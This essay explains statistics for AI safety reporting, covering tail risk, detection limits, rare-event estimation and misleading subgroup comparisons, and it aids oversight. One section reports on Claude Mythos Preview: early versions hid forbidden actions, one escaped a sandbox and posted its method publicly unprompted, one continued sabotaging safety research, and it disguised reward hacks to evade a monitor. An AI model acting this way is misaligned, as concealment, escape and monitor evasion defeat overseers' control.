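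Finally, the method cannot detect behaviour below a certain rate, which OpenAI's post puts at one in 200,000 messages. A service that handles 100 million messages a day could have 500 cases a day of a behaviour at that rate. Estimating rarer events takes other methods, such as oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards. The paper's audit for new kinds of misbehaviour had a higher limit. It could rule them out only above about one in 35,000 responses, and only if it never overlooked anything that appeared at least ten times in the sample.

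### When an average is enough

An average rate can be enough to base a decision on if the harm from any one case is bounded, the cases are numerous and largely independent, and the mix of tasks stays stable. Needless requests for confirmation nearly meet all three conditions. Each one wastes a little of someone's time, millions of people use ChatGPT separately, and the behavior doesn't depend much on unusual tasks. The rate forecast from the simulation was 22.6 per 100,000, and the real rate was 17.6. That difference wouldn't change any reasonable decision about releasing the model, and reading the individual transcripts would add little.

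**Bounded harm** matters because total harm depends on frequency multiplied by severity. If each of the estimated 56 harassing responses per 100,000 counts as one unit of harm, harassment contributes 0.00056 units per response. A catastrophe that happens once in ten million responses and does a million units of harm contributes 0.1 units per response, nearly 180 times as much. A simulation of a million responses would have about a 90% chance of containing no such catastrophe, and its average would then look excellent. The bounded-harm condition fails for any agent that can destroy data or attack other systems.

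The need for **many independent cases** is easy to overlook when the number of cases is large. In the invented week of 100,000 agent tasks, 290 involved a violation, a rate of 0.29%. If the tasks were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.03 percentage points. If the tasks instead ran in 100 batches of 1,000, with each batch sharing the same instructions and a correlation of 0.1 between tasks in a batch, the effective sample size would be 100,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.1), or about 990. The margin of error would grow to about 0.33 points, so the true rate could plausibly be double the reported one. Copies of one model can also share a flaw that a single unusual instruction would trigger in all of them, and a sample without that instruction would not reveal the flaw.

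A stable mix of tasks is hard to guarantee, even for chat. Williams and colleagues found that the rate for the typical category varied more from week to week under one model than it did from one model to the next. OpenAI's adjustments to the models' instructions during those weeks may explain some of this variation. Either way, recent traffic is likely to give a better forecast than a long historical sample.

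Larger changes are more serious. The researchers describe their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled, and caution against relying on them after a sudden expansion in what a model can do. An overseer deciding whether to give agents write access to live systems for the first time faces that kind of change. Even a precise rate from the agents' read-only work would come from a period when they could not do the damage that write access makes possible.

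## The case for reporting the worst outcomes

When most of the harm comes from rare events, an average can be accurate and still useless to an overseer. Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 tasks a month. One task in 100 causes a mishap that costs $100 to fix, and one in a million destroys something worth $10 million. Mishaps cost an average of $1 per task and disasters cost $10, so the long-run average is $11. But about 90% of months have no disaster and average about $1 per task, while a month with one disaster averages about $101. The company could therefore report its monthly average correctly for years without any of the figures being close to $11.

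Knowing the true average wouldn't be enough either. A company can budget for a cost of $11 on every task, but a sudden loss of $10 million might close it. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that when losses have a long tail, the mean doesn't summarise the tail, which is the part that matters. In a pilot review of ten papers on alignment (keeping an AI system's aims and behaviour acceptable to people), Navaie found that four reported worst-case or adversarial results. With so few papers, the true share could be anywhere from 17% to 69%.

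### A better-behaved model can carry more risk

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited set of partners. The company called it the best-aligned model it had released, on essentially every dimension it could measure, and also the model that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The LessWrong post *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* reproduces the passage, in which Anthropic gives three reasons:

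- A more capable model can do more harm when it acts on a bad aim or a dangerous misunderstanding, and Mythos Preview was exceptionally strong at cybersecurity.
- It often completes tasks in ways that an average user wouldn't expect, which makes casual oversight harder.
- People can get more out of it by giving it more autonomy and more powerful tools, so they have a reason to watch it less closely.

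The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes Anthropic's comparison of the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice. For example, if a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but each incident does ten times the harm, the harm per task is five times as high. A report that gives only the rate of incidents would show a 50% improvement.

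Some of Anthropic's own findings show that a low rate of bad behaviour is weak evidence of safety. Earlier versions of Mythos Preview took actions they seemed to recognise as forbidden, and then tried to hide them, in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. At a million interactions a day, that could still mean almost ten cases a day. In a separate test, a simulated user asked an early version to break out of an isolated computer and send a message to a researcher. It did so, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. A violation rate would give this incident the same weight as a minor violation, such as a badly named file.

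In an automated audit of more than 40 traits, Mythos Preview improved on all but two. But when Anthropic placed the model partway through an attempt to compromise safety research, it continued in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. An overseer who saw only the average across traits would probably miss this increase.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the overall risk from the model "very low, but higher than for previous models". It separates the chance that the model attempts something harmful from the chance that the attempt succeeds. Misbehaviour rates are mainly evidence about attempts, and a more capable model can be more likely to succeed even if it makes fewer attempts.

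### What a count of zero can show

A report on the worst outcomes will often record no severe events. If a severe event has probability p in each case, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An overseer who sees no events in n cases can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, if no severe events occur in 10,000 tasks, the overseer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.03%.

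The rule shows how much evidence a strong safety claim needs. Navaie cites commercial aviation's design target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Demonstrating this from operating records alone would take three billion flight-hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years of constant flight for a single aircraft. Regulators therefore need evidence about how the aircraft could fail, in addition to its safety record.

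The rule assumes that the grader catches every event. If it catches only a share s, the chance that it flags an event in any one case is ps, and the upper bound becomes 3/(ns). OpenAI's monitor found no events of the highest severity in tens of millions of trajectories. The table uses ten million as a round figure and treats the trajectories as independent.

| Share of severe cases the monitor catches | Upper bound on the true rate | Severe cases this allows in the next 100 million |
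|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3 per million | 30 |
| 50% | 0.6 per million | 60 |
| 10% | 3 per million | 300 |
| 1% | 30 per million | 3,000 |
| Unknown | None | Any number |

The last row follows because s is unknown and could be close to zero, and a monitor that catches nothing reports zero severe cases no matter what the agents do.

A developer can estimate s by planting known cases and counting how many the grader catches. The rule of three applies here too. If the grader catches all 30 planted cases, its miss rate is probably below 3/30, so s is at least about 90%. The bound on severe events then rises only slightly, from 3/n to about 3.3/n. (Since the two estimates can each be wrong 5% of the time, the overseer can be only about 90% confident in the combined result.)

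Planted cases are useful only if they resemble the real ones, which is hard to ensure. Anthropic tested a monitor that looks for reward hacking during training, where a model earns a high score without doing the intended work. The monitor detected about 90% of the kinds of hack tested often enough to rate them a severe issue. This is a share of kinds of hack, so it isn't quite the same as s. Anthropic then took hacks that the monitor caught reliably and had Mythos Preview disguise them. None dropped below the severe level when the model had one attempt at each, but about 40% did when it had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard, because it doesn't train its models against this monitor. Even so, a monitor's s may be much higher for careless misbehaviour than for misbehaviour that a model tries to hide.

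Correlated cases weaken the bound further, just as they widen the margin of error of an average. Suppose the ten million trajectories come from 500 teams, each with its own standing instructions for its agents, and those instructions alone determine whether the agents ever do something severe. There are then only 500 independent cases, so a clean record shows only that fewer than about 0.6% of such sets of instructions are dangerous. The next team to join could have a dangerous set, and its agents might then fail in thousands of tasks.

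### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Finance has two common measures of bad outcomes. **Value at risk** at 99% is the loss that 99% of cases don't exceed. **Expected shortfall** at 99% is the average loss over the worst 1% of cases. The table applies both measures to three invented systems with the same average loss.

| Measure | Loses 5 every time | Loses 1,000 in 0.5% of cases | Loses 10,000 in 0.05% of cases |
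|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 99% value at risk | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% expected shortfall | 5 | 500 | 500 |
| 99.9% expected shortfall | 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

In the middle system, 99.5% of cases have no loss, so the 99% value at risk is 0. By this measure, the two systems capable of a disaster look safer than the system that never has one. Expected shortfall corrects this by averaging the losses in the worst 1% of cases. For the middle system, half of those cases have a loss of 1,000 and the other half have none, so the expected shortfall is 500.

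But the 99% expected shortfall can't separate the last two systems, even though one has disasters ten times as large. All of their losses fall within the worst 1% of cases, so the figure is simply 100 times the average. Only the 99.9% level separates them. A reporter that may choose the level can therefore still choose how bad the tail looks, and an overseer should ask for several levels and the largest single loss. (Changing the model behind a tail measure can matter as much, as a later section shows with JPMorgan's value at risk.)

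The definition of expected shortfall can also cause problems. Some papers define it as the average of all losses at or above the value at risk. The middle system's value at risk is 0, so that average would include every case, and its expected shortfall would drop from 500 to 5.

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, use this definition, although it probably makes little difference there because their scores are spread over a continuous scale. They tested eleven language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 judged each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims, and the researchers combined these scores into one risk score per prompt. The first two judges were also among the eleven models tested. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nearly the same mean risk, at 0.463 and 0.449. Their 95% expected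 shortfalls were 3.499 and 3.782, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly better on average but about 8% worse on its worst prompts.

The two measures disagree here, but only mildly. The worst 5% of 901 prompts is about 45 prompts, and Abhishek and colleagues warn that models with neighbouring scores are often statistically indistinguishable. Their abstract reports more than twofold differences in tail risk between models with similar averages, but no such pair appears in their table of results. Ranking the eleven models by mean gives the same order as ranking them by expected shortfall, except for this one swap. The mean seems a fairly good guide to the tail for offensive or misleading text, where no single response is catastrophic. The argument for tail measures is stronger for agents that can delete a database.

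### Estimating behaviour too rare to observe

Tail measures describe the cases in a sample, so they can't help if the sample contains no disasters. Deployment simulation, for example, can't detect behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Several newer methods are designed to estimate lower rates without testing billions of cases.

**Extrapolation** starts from near misses. Jones and colleagues (2025) proposed giving each test prompt a score for how close the model came to failing, such as the probability that its response would be harmful. This works even if no test prompt caused an actual failure. On a suitable scale, the highest scores often follow a pattern that a straight line can describe:

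log S(τ) ≈ aτ + b

Here S(τ) is the share of prompts that score above τ, and a and b come from fitting the line to the highest scores. Suppose one prompt in 100 scores above 2, one in 1,000 above 3, and one in 10,000 above 4. The share falls tenfold with each extra point, so the line predicts that one prompt in a million will score above 6. If a score above 6 would be a serious failure, the developer has a warning after testing only 10,000 prompts.

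Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that this forecast assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the observed scores and that the test prompts include the kinds that will cause the worst failures. A type of prompt that makes up one in a hundred million would probably be missing from a test of a million prompts, but would appear about a hundred times in ten billion. If that type caused the worst failures, the forecast would not account for them.

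They tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, which is more dangerous for an overseer than overestimating it. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the predicted probability was about 60 times too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures fall closer to the forecast line. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error on new prompts by a factor of about 60. It also reduced the worst-case risk about as much as training directly against that risk did. The approach is promising, but it makes the forecast a training target, so an overseer would want to check the forecast on prompts the developer hadn't chosen.

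**Importance sampling** makes failures common and then corrects for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, create a deliberately unsafe copy of a model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. They sample responses from this copy, have a judge model mark the harmful ones, and weight each by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If the copy is 100 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful response, that response counts as one hundredth of a case. With k samples x₁ to xₖ, the estimate is:

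(1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

The probability that the original model gives the response is p, the probability that the unsafe copy gives it is q, and h is 1 if the judge labels the response harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average as long as the copy could produce every response that the original could.

In tests on 313 harmful requests and five small open models, the method generally matched the results of sampling each original model 10,000 times, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. From 500 samples, it could estimate the probability of a behaviour that occurs in around one in 10,000 responses. Sampling the original model 500 times would miss such a behaviour about 95% of the time.

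The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside overseers rarely have, and it can be no more accurate than its judge. The researchers tested only single responses, not agents working through long tasks. They also left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples had produced no harm, so the comparison doesn't check the lowest estimates. One of these was 5 in a trillion, for a question to the model Phi-4 about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. When the researchers reworded that question in 25 ways, the most harmful version had an estimated probability of 1.5 in 1,000, which is 300 million times higher. An extremely low estimate for one prompt therefore offers little reassurance about other wordings of the same request.

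Angell and colleagues also used estimates from 30% of their reworded prompts to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the prompts randomly, so versions of the same question were in both groups, which made this an easier test than predicting entirely new kinds of request. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing severe failures may itself be dangerous.

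Sequential sampling requires only the ability to send prompts and read responses. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (September 2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues used it to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive output. They started with random prompts, kept the 10% with the worst results, generated variations on those, and repeated the process.

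With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the worst 10% of the first prompts produced at least 878 tokens of output. The worst 10% of the next group reached 1,719 tokens, and the worst 10% of the third reached 8,118. In the last group, about a third reached the target of 20,000. Multiplying these shares (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335) gives a probability of about one in 3,000 of reaching the target. This estimate took 3,700 prompts, and the same number of random prompts would have produced only about one such response.

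The method's average estimates fell within the 95% intervals from direct sampling in four configurations where such sampling was practical. Eshra and colleagues don't claim the same accuracy for much rarer events. The estimates vary widely between models, but they also depend heavily on the prompts, which the researchers generate using a small language model's vocabulary and a random number generator. Switching to a different small model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The researchers therefore present their figures as a way to compare models on the same artificial prompts, not as estimates of how often real users will see the behaviour.

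The method also depends on intermediate steps. Output can grow gradually from 878 tokens to 20,000, so each group of prompts shows where to look next. If an agent either deletes a database or doesn't, there may be no intermediate results to guide the search, unless someone can define a sensible score for how close the agent came.

### Improving a score by accepting rare disasters

Reporting an average can also encourage trading small, frequent harms for rare, large ones. Investors know this problem from the Sharpe ratio, which divides a fund's average return above the risk-free rate by the standard deviation of those returns. *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch, 2007) showed that a manager with no skill can raise this ratio by giving up large gains and accepting rare crashes. For example, a fund that sells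 insurance against a market crash collects steady premiums until the crash comes.

Suppose a fund beats the risk-free rate by 1% in 199 months and loses 60% in one. Over all 200 months, its annual Sharpe ratio is a respectable 0.56. Before the crash, the returns don't vary, so the ratio is infinite.

Goetzmann and colleagues derived a measure that resists this:

Θ = 1 / [(1 − ρ)Δt] × ln{ (1/T) × Σ [(1 + rₜ) / (1 + fₜ)]^(1 − ρ) }

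Here rₜ is the fund's return in period t, fₜ is the risk-free rate, T is the number of periods and Δt is the length of each period in years. The number ρ sets how heavily the measure penalises large losses. With ρ = 3, the fund's score over the 200 months is about −4% a year, so an investor with that aversion to risk would have done better in a risk-free account.

The measure has to meet four conditions. It must rise whenever returns rise, so that it rewards real gains. It must be concave, which means taking a gamble with the same average return lowers the score. It must add up period by period, so that a manager can't gain by changing strategy in response to earlier results. And it must have the power form shown above, which makes it consistent with market equilibrium. Under these conditions, one can set ρ so that a manager with no special information can't expect to score higher than by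 holding the benchmark portfolio.

The word "expect" matters because no formula applied to past returns can include a loss that hasn't happened yet. After 199 months without a crash, the fund's score would be about +12% a year.

This applies to safety reports only by analogy, and the theorem doesn't carry over. Harm from AI agents has no market price or benchmark portfolio, so an overseer would have to choose ρ by judgement. A grader's severity scores are also much easier to dispute than a fund's returns. The first three conditions still suggest useful requirements for a safety score. More harm should never improve it, swapping many small harms for a rare large one with the same average should make it worse, and earlier results shouldn't change how much the next incident counts. The score should also cover fixed periods such as weeks. If it averaged over tasks, a reporter could still dilute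 a disaster by adding trivial tasks.

### Objections to worst-case figures

Tail estimates can be very uncertain, which is a fair objection to basing decisions on them. A 99% expected shortfall from 1,000 cases depends on only the ten worst, and one more disaster could double it. But an average has the same problem when a few events cause most of the harm. In the opening example, the monthly average was either about $1 or about $101, and a report from a quiet month would not have shown that uncertainty. Many decisions don't need a precise estimate. If an overseer would stop the agents at any rate above one disaster in a million tasks, an upper bound of one in ten million is enough, even if the true rate is far lower. When the bound is too high to support a decision, the overseer at least learns that more evidence is needed.

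The worst case found also depends on how thoroughly someone searches. When Angell and colleagues took a single response to each of their 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them. After 10,000 responses to each, it had complied at least once with 74.0%. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%. A developer that searches thoroughly will therefore report worse results than one that barely searches, which gives developers a reason to search less.

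The best reply is to report a probability wherever possible, since more searching makes a probability estimate more precise without pushing it steadily upward. If only the worst case found is available, the report should state how many prompts and attempts the search used, and comparisons between models should use the same numbers of each. This works well for automated tests but less well for human experts, because 100 hours from one team may find far more than 100 hours from another.

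The objection that a reporter can understate the severity of a case is most serious when the reporter has an interest in looking safe. Moving one case from "critical" to "moderate" barely changes an average over 300 violations, but it can remove the only entry in a report of critical events. The choice of judge matters even without bias. When Abhishek and colleagues removed either the Claude or the Gemini judge, three of the 55 pairwise comparisons between models changed direction. The Claude judge was also one of the models tested and had the lowest risk score, although the judges didn't know which model had written each response.

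Tail figures depend on few cases, which makes them easier to distort than averages but also easier to check. An outside reviewer can't reread 100,000 logs but can reread the worst 50. Definitions based on facts, such as "destroyed data that the agent had no permission to delete", also leave less room for judgement than labels such as "critical". The reviewer should also read a random sample of the cases that the grader rated as less severe, because a mislabelled disaster would be among them.

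## The case for reporting by subgroup, and how subgroups can be chosen to mislead

Suppose the company in the invented week wants to know whether its new agents are safer than the version they replaced. The old version also completed 100,000 tasks in a week, but half of its tasks involved write access to live systems, compared with a tenth of the new version's.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
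| Read-only tasks | 40 violations in 50,000 (0.08%) | 90 violations in 90,000 (0.10%) |
| Write-access tasks | 800 violations in 50,000 (1.6%) | 200 violations in 10,000 (2.0%) |
| All tasks | 840 violations in 100,000 (0.84%) | 290 violations in 100,000 (0.29%) |

The company could truthfully report that its violation rate fell by about two-thirds, even though the new version's rate is 25% higher on both read-only and write-access tasks. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds in every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are pooled. Reporting a separate rate for each subgroup reveals the reversal immediately, whereas reading the worst 50 cases wouldn't, because both versions could have produced similar disasters.

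### A weighted average whose weights change

A pooled rate is an average of the stratum rates, weighted by each stratum's share of the tasks. If w is the share of tasks with write access, then:

pooled rate = w × (write-access rate) + (1 − w) × (read-only rate)

For the old version, this is 0.5 × 1.6% + 0.5 × 0.08% = 0.84%. For the new version, it is 0.1 × 2.0% + 0.9 × 0.10% = 0.29%.

Both the rates and the mix of tasks changed between versions. The higher rates add 0.058 percentage points at the new mix, and the smaller share of write-access work removes 0.608 points at the old rates. The net change is a fall of 0.55 points, so the change in mix accounts for more than the whole improvement.

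In *Can you Trust the Trend?*, Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman (2018) derived the same two effects for trends in general. They also showed that the paradox can occur only if the mix of cases differs between the things being compared and the outcome differs between strata. If both versions had done the same mix of tasks, the pooled rates could not have reversed the order.

With two strata, Simpson's paradox also requires both rates in one stratum to be lower than both rates in the other, as Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan (2024) note in *Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle*. In the example, 0.08% and 0.10% are both below 1.6% and 2.0%. The paradox therefore requires the kind of task to affect the outcome more than the version does. This is likely to be common with agents, since write access can matter far more than a modest change in the model. In the example, write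 access raises the violation rate twentyfold, while the new version raises it by a quarter.

A smaller shift in the mix than the one in the example could have the same effect. The new version would have a lower pooled rate than the old one whenever write-access tasks made up less than about 39% of its work.

The pooled rate is also a poor basis for deciding whether to expand the agents' access. If the company gave the new version write access in half of its next 100,000 tasks, it would expect 290 violations based on the pooled rate but 1,050 based on the stratum rates.

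The mix can also change as people or cases drop out. Alipourfard and colleagues recount an example about former prisoners, whose rate of return to prison falls over time. The rate would fall even if some of them always reoffended and the rest never did, because those who return to prison leave the group under study. The falling rate alone therefore doesn't show that people become less likely to offend as they get older.

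The same could happen with agents. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agent setups and retires each one after its first violation. In any week, 100 of the setups each have a 50% chance of a violation, and the other 900 never commit one. The expected violation rate falls from 5% in the first week to about 2.6% in the second and 1.4% in the third. The company has reduced its risk by removing dangerous setups, but no setup has become safer with experience, so a new batch with the same mix would start at 5% again.

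### Tesla's Autopilot and the roads where people used it

In 2018, Tesla began publishing the average distance its cars travelled between crashes, both with and without Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, by the transport researcher Noah Goodall (2023), examined 11 quarters of these reports, from July 2018 to March 2021. On average, the crash rate with Autopilot was 43% lower than in Teslas using only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.

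But people used Autopilot mostly on freeways, where crashes are less frequent. A study of 28 cars, mostly Teslas, found that 93% of the distance driven with Autopilot was on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour, compared with 30% of the distance driven manually. In a much larger US study of people driving their own cars, crashes of roughly comparable severity were 2.01 times as frequent per mile off freeways as on them.

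Goodall used a method called **standardisation**, which recalculates two rates as if both groups had the same mix of conditions. For the first quarter of 2021, it works as follows:

1. Tesla's figures gave 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot. If f is the freeway rate and the rate elsewhere is 2.01f, then 0.93f + 0.07 × 2.01f = 23.9. This gives about 22.3 on freeways and 44.9 elsewhere.
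2. In the larger study, 28% of the distance was on freeways. With that mix, the Autopilot rate is 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9, or about 38.6.
3. The same calculation raises the rate for manual driving only slightly, from 48.8 to 49.5.

Autopilot's advantage therefore shrinks from 51% to 22% for the quarter, and from 43% to 10% over all 11 quarters. In two of the 11 quarters, under Goodall's assumptions, Autopilot had a higher crash rate on both kinds of road but a lower rate overall.

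Driver age also matters. Under-25s made up 12% of licensed drivers in the US but less than 1% of Tesla owners in one survey, and they crash about twice as often as the average driver. Adjusting for age raised Tesla's reported crash rates by about 11%. The adjustment applies to Tesla owners whether or not they are using Autopilot, so it is useful mainly for comparing Teslas with general driving. But Goodall concluded that the two could not be compared directly, because Tesla's definition of a crash was too unclear to match with national data.

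The 10% figure is uncertain. Tesla didn't publish crash rates by type of road, so Goodall had to assume that Autopilot crashes, too, were 2.01 times as frequent off freeways. If Autopilot was unusually bad on city streets, the true ratio would be higher. The strata may also hide differences within them. For example, drivers often switch Autopilot off before changing lanes or leaving a freeway, which are riskier than staying in a lane. A company with complete agent logs could calculate each stratum's rate directly instead of assuming a ratio, but those rates could still hide differences within the strata.

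In January 2023, Tesla revised its past reports and replaced its two non-Autopilot categories with one, according to *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024). For the first quarter of 2021, the old reports gave 48.8 crashes per 100 million miles for manual driving with active safety features and 102.2 without them. The new combined rate was 101.6, and the revised Autopilot rate was 21.6. The revisions increased Autopilot's advantage over the baseline from 51% to 79%.

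A weighted average must lie between the rates it combines, so if a merged rate falls outside the range of the old rates, the underlying data must also have changed. By Goodall's count, Tesla's combined rate was higher than both of the old rates in eight of the 11 quarters. Tesla had said that it was removing duplicate records and events in which no airbag or other restraint deployed.

The first quarter of 2021 is also odd, because its combined rate of 101.6 implies that active safety features were on for only about 1% of the miles driven without Autopilot. But automatic emergency braking turns on by default at the start of every drive, and an earlier study of several hundred cars found that 93% of such systems were on. Missing data could explain this, but Goodall says he can't draw a conclusion without more information from Tesla.

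Developers can publish more useful comparisons. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), who work at the self-driving car company Waymo, used public data from four US states to calculate separate human crash rates for freeways and surface streets, broken down by severity and type of crash. Waymo has a stake in the results, but outsiders can check them against the same public records.

### Splitting the data to reverse an unwelcome total

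A reporter can also use the paradox deliberately. *The Inverse Simpson Paradox* (Percus and Percus, 2018) describes a drug manufacturer whose product, Xinlay, had failed to beat a placebo in two clinical trials with different protocols. The company proposed pooling the trials, which would have made the drug look better than the placebo, but the regulator's panel refused.

The paper is mainly about the opposite tactic, in which a reporter with an unwelcome total looks for a way to split the data so that both parts show the reverse. In another invented comparison, the new version of an agent has 30 violations in 1,000 tasks and the old version has 20. The reporter then sorts the tasks by difficulty.

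| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| "Hard" tasks | 8 violations in 200 (4.0%) | 29 violations in 800 (3.6%) |
| "Easy" tasks | 12 violations in 800 (1.5%) | 1 violation in 200 (0.5%) |
| All tasks | 20 violations in 1,000 (2.0%) | 30 violations in 1,000 (3.0%) |

The reporter can now say that the new version did better on both hard and easy tasks, and had more violations overall only because it did more of the hard ones. This might be true. The same argument is correct for the invented week, where the total is misleading.

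Percus and Percus show that such a split always exists in theory, except in trivial cases, such as when the old version has no violations. The crudest method is to choose the groups so that all the new version's tasks in the first group are clean and all the old version's tasks in the second are violations. The new version then has a violation rate of 0% in the first group, and the old version has a rate of 100% in the second. Nobody would believe a split like that, so they also explain how to make one look more natural.

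To make the difference between two versions disappear, for example, the reporter chooses an "easy" rate λ below both totals and a "hard" rate μ above both. If a version's total rate is P, the share of its tasks to call easy is:

(μ − P) / (μ − λ)

With λ = 1% as the violation rate on easy tasks and μ = 6% as the rate on hard ones, the reporter would call 60% of the new version's tasks easy and 80% of the old version's. The new version would then have 6 violations in 600 easy tasks and 24 in 400 hard ones, and the old version would have 8 in 800 and 12 in 200. The two versions would have the same rate in each subgroup, so the subgroup results would not show that the overall rate is 3% for the new version and 2% for the old one.

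Significance tests offer some protection when samples are small. In the table, the new version leads by about a quarter of a standard error on hard tasks and about 1.5 standard errors on easy tasks. Neither lead is convincing, and the original gap between 20 and 30 violations isn't either. But agent logs are large. With 100,000 tasks for each version and the same proportions, the leads would be about 2.4 and 15 standard errors if the tasks were independent, and both would pass the usual test.

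A rigged split can also look much like a legitimate one. In a simplified example from Percus and Percus, 90% of patients recover at Hospital A and 80% at Hospital B. But Hospital B does better both with patients who arrive in good shape (98.3% recover, against 96.7% at Hospital A) and with those who arrive in poor shape (52.5% against 30%). Its overall rate is lower because 40% of its patients arrive in poor shape, compared with 10% at Hospital A.

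They then calculated how someone who knew only the totals would divide the patients to make the best case for Hospital B. That person would place 93.5% of Hospital A's patients and 73.8% of Hospital B's in the "good shape" group, which is not very different from the real figures of 90% and 60%. The line between good and poor shape is also vague enough that a hospital could defend either version.

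### Choosing between the pooled and split figures

Splitting the data exposed a misleading total in the invented week but created a misleading comparison in the inverse example, so an overseer can't default to either pooled or split figures. The right choice depends on how the cases ended up in each group, which the violation counts don't show.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a causal rule for making this choice, building on earlier work by the statisticians Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick. Under this rule, analysts adjust for things that influenced both which version was used and the outcome, but not for things that the version changed. Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan explain the rule with two of Lindley and Novick's examples. If patients' sex affects both whether they receive a treatment and whether they recover, analysts should compare patients of the same sex. If one variety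 of plant grows taller than another, and taller plants have higher yields, comparing only plants of the same height would remove part of the variety's effect on yield.

The invented week could call for either answer:

- Suppose managers gave the new version mostly read-only work as a precaution. Their decision affected both which version did each task and how likely a violation was, so the overseer should compare the versions within each stratum. The new version is worse.
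- Suppose instead that the company assigned similar tasks to both versions at random, and the new version requested write access less often. Its restraint is part of what changed, so the overseer should use the pooled rates. Switching to the new version really did reduce violations from 0.84% to 0.29% of tasks.

In the second case, the stratum rates could mislead. If the new version requested write access only when a task required it, its remaining write-access tasks might be riskier than the old version's. Its 2.0% rate would then be compatible with more careful behaviour. The overseer would still want to check that the new version was completing the work, since an agent can also avoid violations by doing less.

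Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan criticize the causal rule, arguing that the causal story is doubtful even in the textbook examples. A patient's sex need not affect the choice of treatment, and a plant's genes may affect both its variety and its height. They propose looking for a common cause that would explain the link between the strata and the other variables, and prove that the split figures give the right direction if the common cause and the other variables each have only two possible values. If the common cause has three or more values, either the pooled or the split figures could be right. An overseer would rarely know enough about an unobserved cause to count its values, and so would still need to ask how the company assigned the tasks.

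The causal rule also explains why an overseer should be suspicious of labels assigned after the outcome is known. A grader that has just read how an agent deleted a database is more likely to call the task "hard" than one that has read only the instructions. The label then depends partly on what the agent did, so adjusting for the label can hide the harm the overseer is trying to measure.

In the inverse example, the reporter called 80% of the new version's tasks hard but only 20% of the old version's. If the company had assigned the tasks at random, chance could not plausibly explain that gap, so the overseer would know that the labels were unreliable. If managers had assigned the tasks, the gap might reflect a real difference in difficulty. The overseer could then have another grader judge each task's difficulty from its instructions alone, without knowing which version did it or the outcome.

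### How a flattering subgroup can be found

A reporter can present just one subgroup in which the result looks good, such as "the new version had fewer violations in customer support tasks", without splitting the rest of the data. The number of possible subgroups grows quickly with the number of recorded attributes. If a log records ten yes-or-no attributes for each task, a subgroup can require "yes", require "no" or accept either value for each attribute, which makes 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible subgroups, including the one that contains every task.

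Most of those subgroups would sound contrived, but 200 of them can be described with only one or two attributes. If the two versions were equally safe, the new one would still look better in nearly half of the 200 by chance, leaving out ties. A reporter could probably find several of those that sound sensible.

Software can also do this search. Agmon, Gilad and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Convincing Views to Endorse a Claim*, built an algorithm that takes a claim that is false for a whole dataset and finds natural-looking subgroups in which it is true. It works in three main steps:

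1. It lists combinations of attributes, usually no more than two at a time, and uses quick estimates to put the most promising first.
2. For each combination, a single database query finds all the subgroups above a minimum size in which the claim holds.
3. It scores how natural each subgroup seems. One score is the share of the data the subgroup covers. Another is the statistical significance of the difference, and a third uses a language model to judge how closely the subgroup's description relates to the outcome. Two more measure how strongly the attributes are associated with the outcome.

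The researchers tested the algorithm on census records for 1.4 million Americans, in which men had a higher average income than women. They asked it for subgroups in which women earned more. It found 27 occupations, including medical transcriptionists and tutors, as well as less obvious groups. Searching all 7,260 attributes and pairs of attributes took more than an hour and a half. With its best ordering, the algorithm took 76 seconds to find a set of subgroups with 95% of the highest possible naturalness score, averaged over the five measures.

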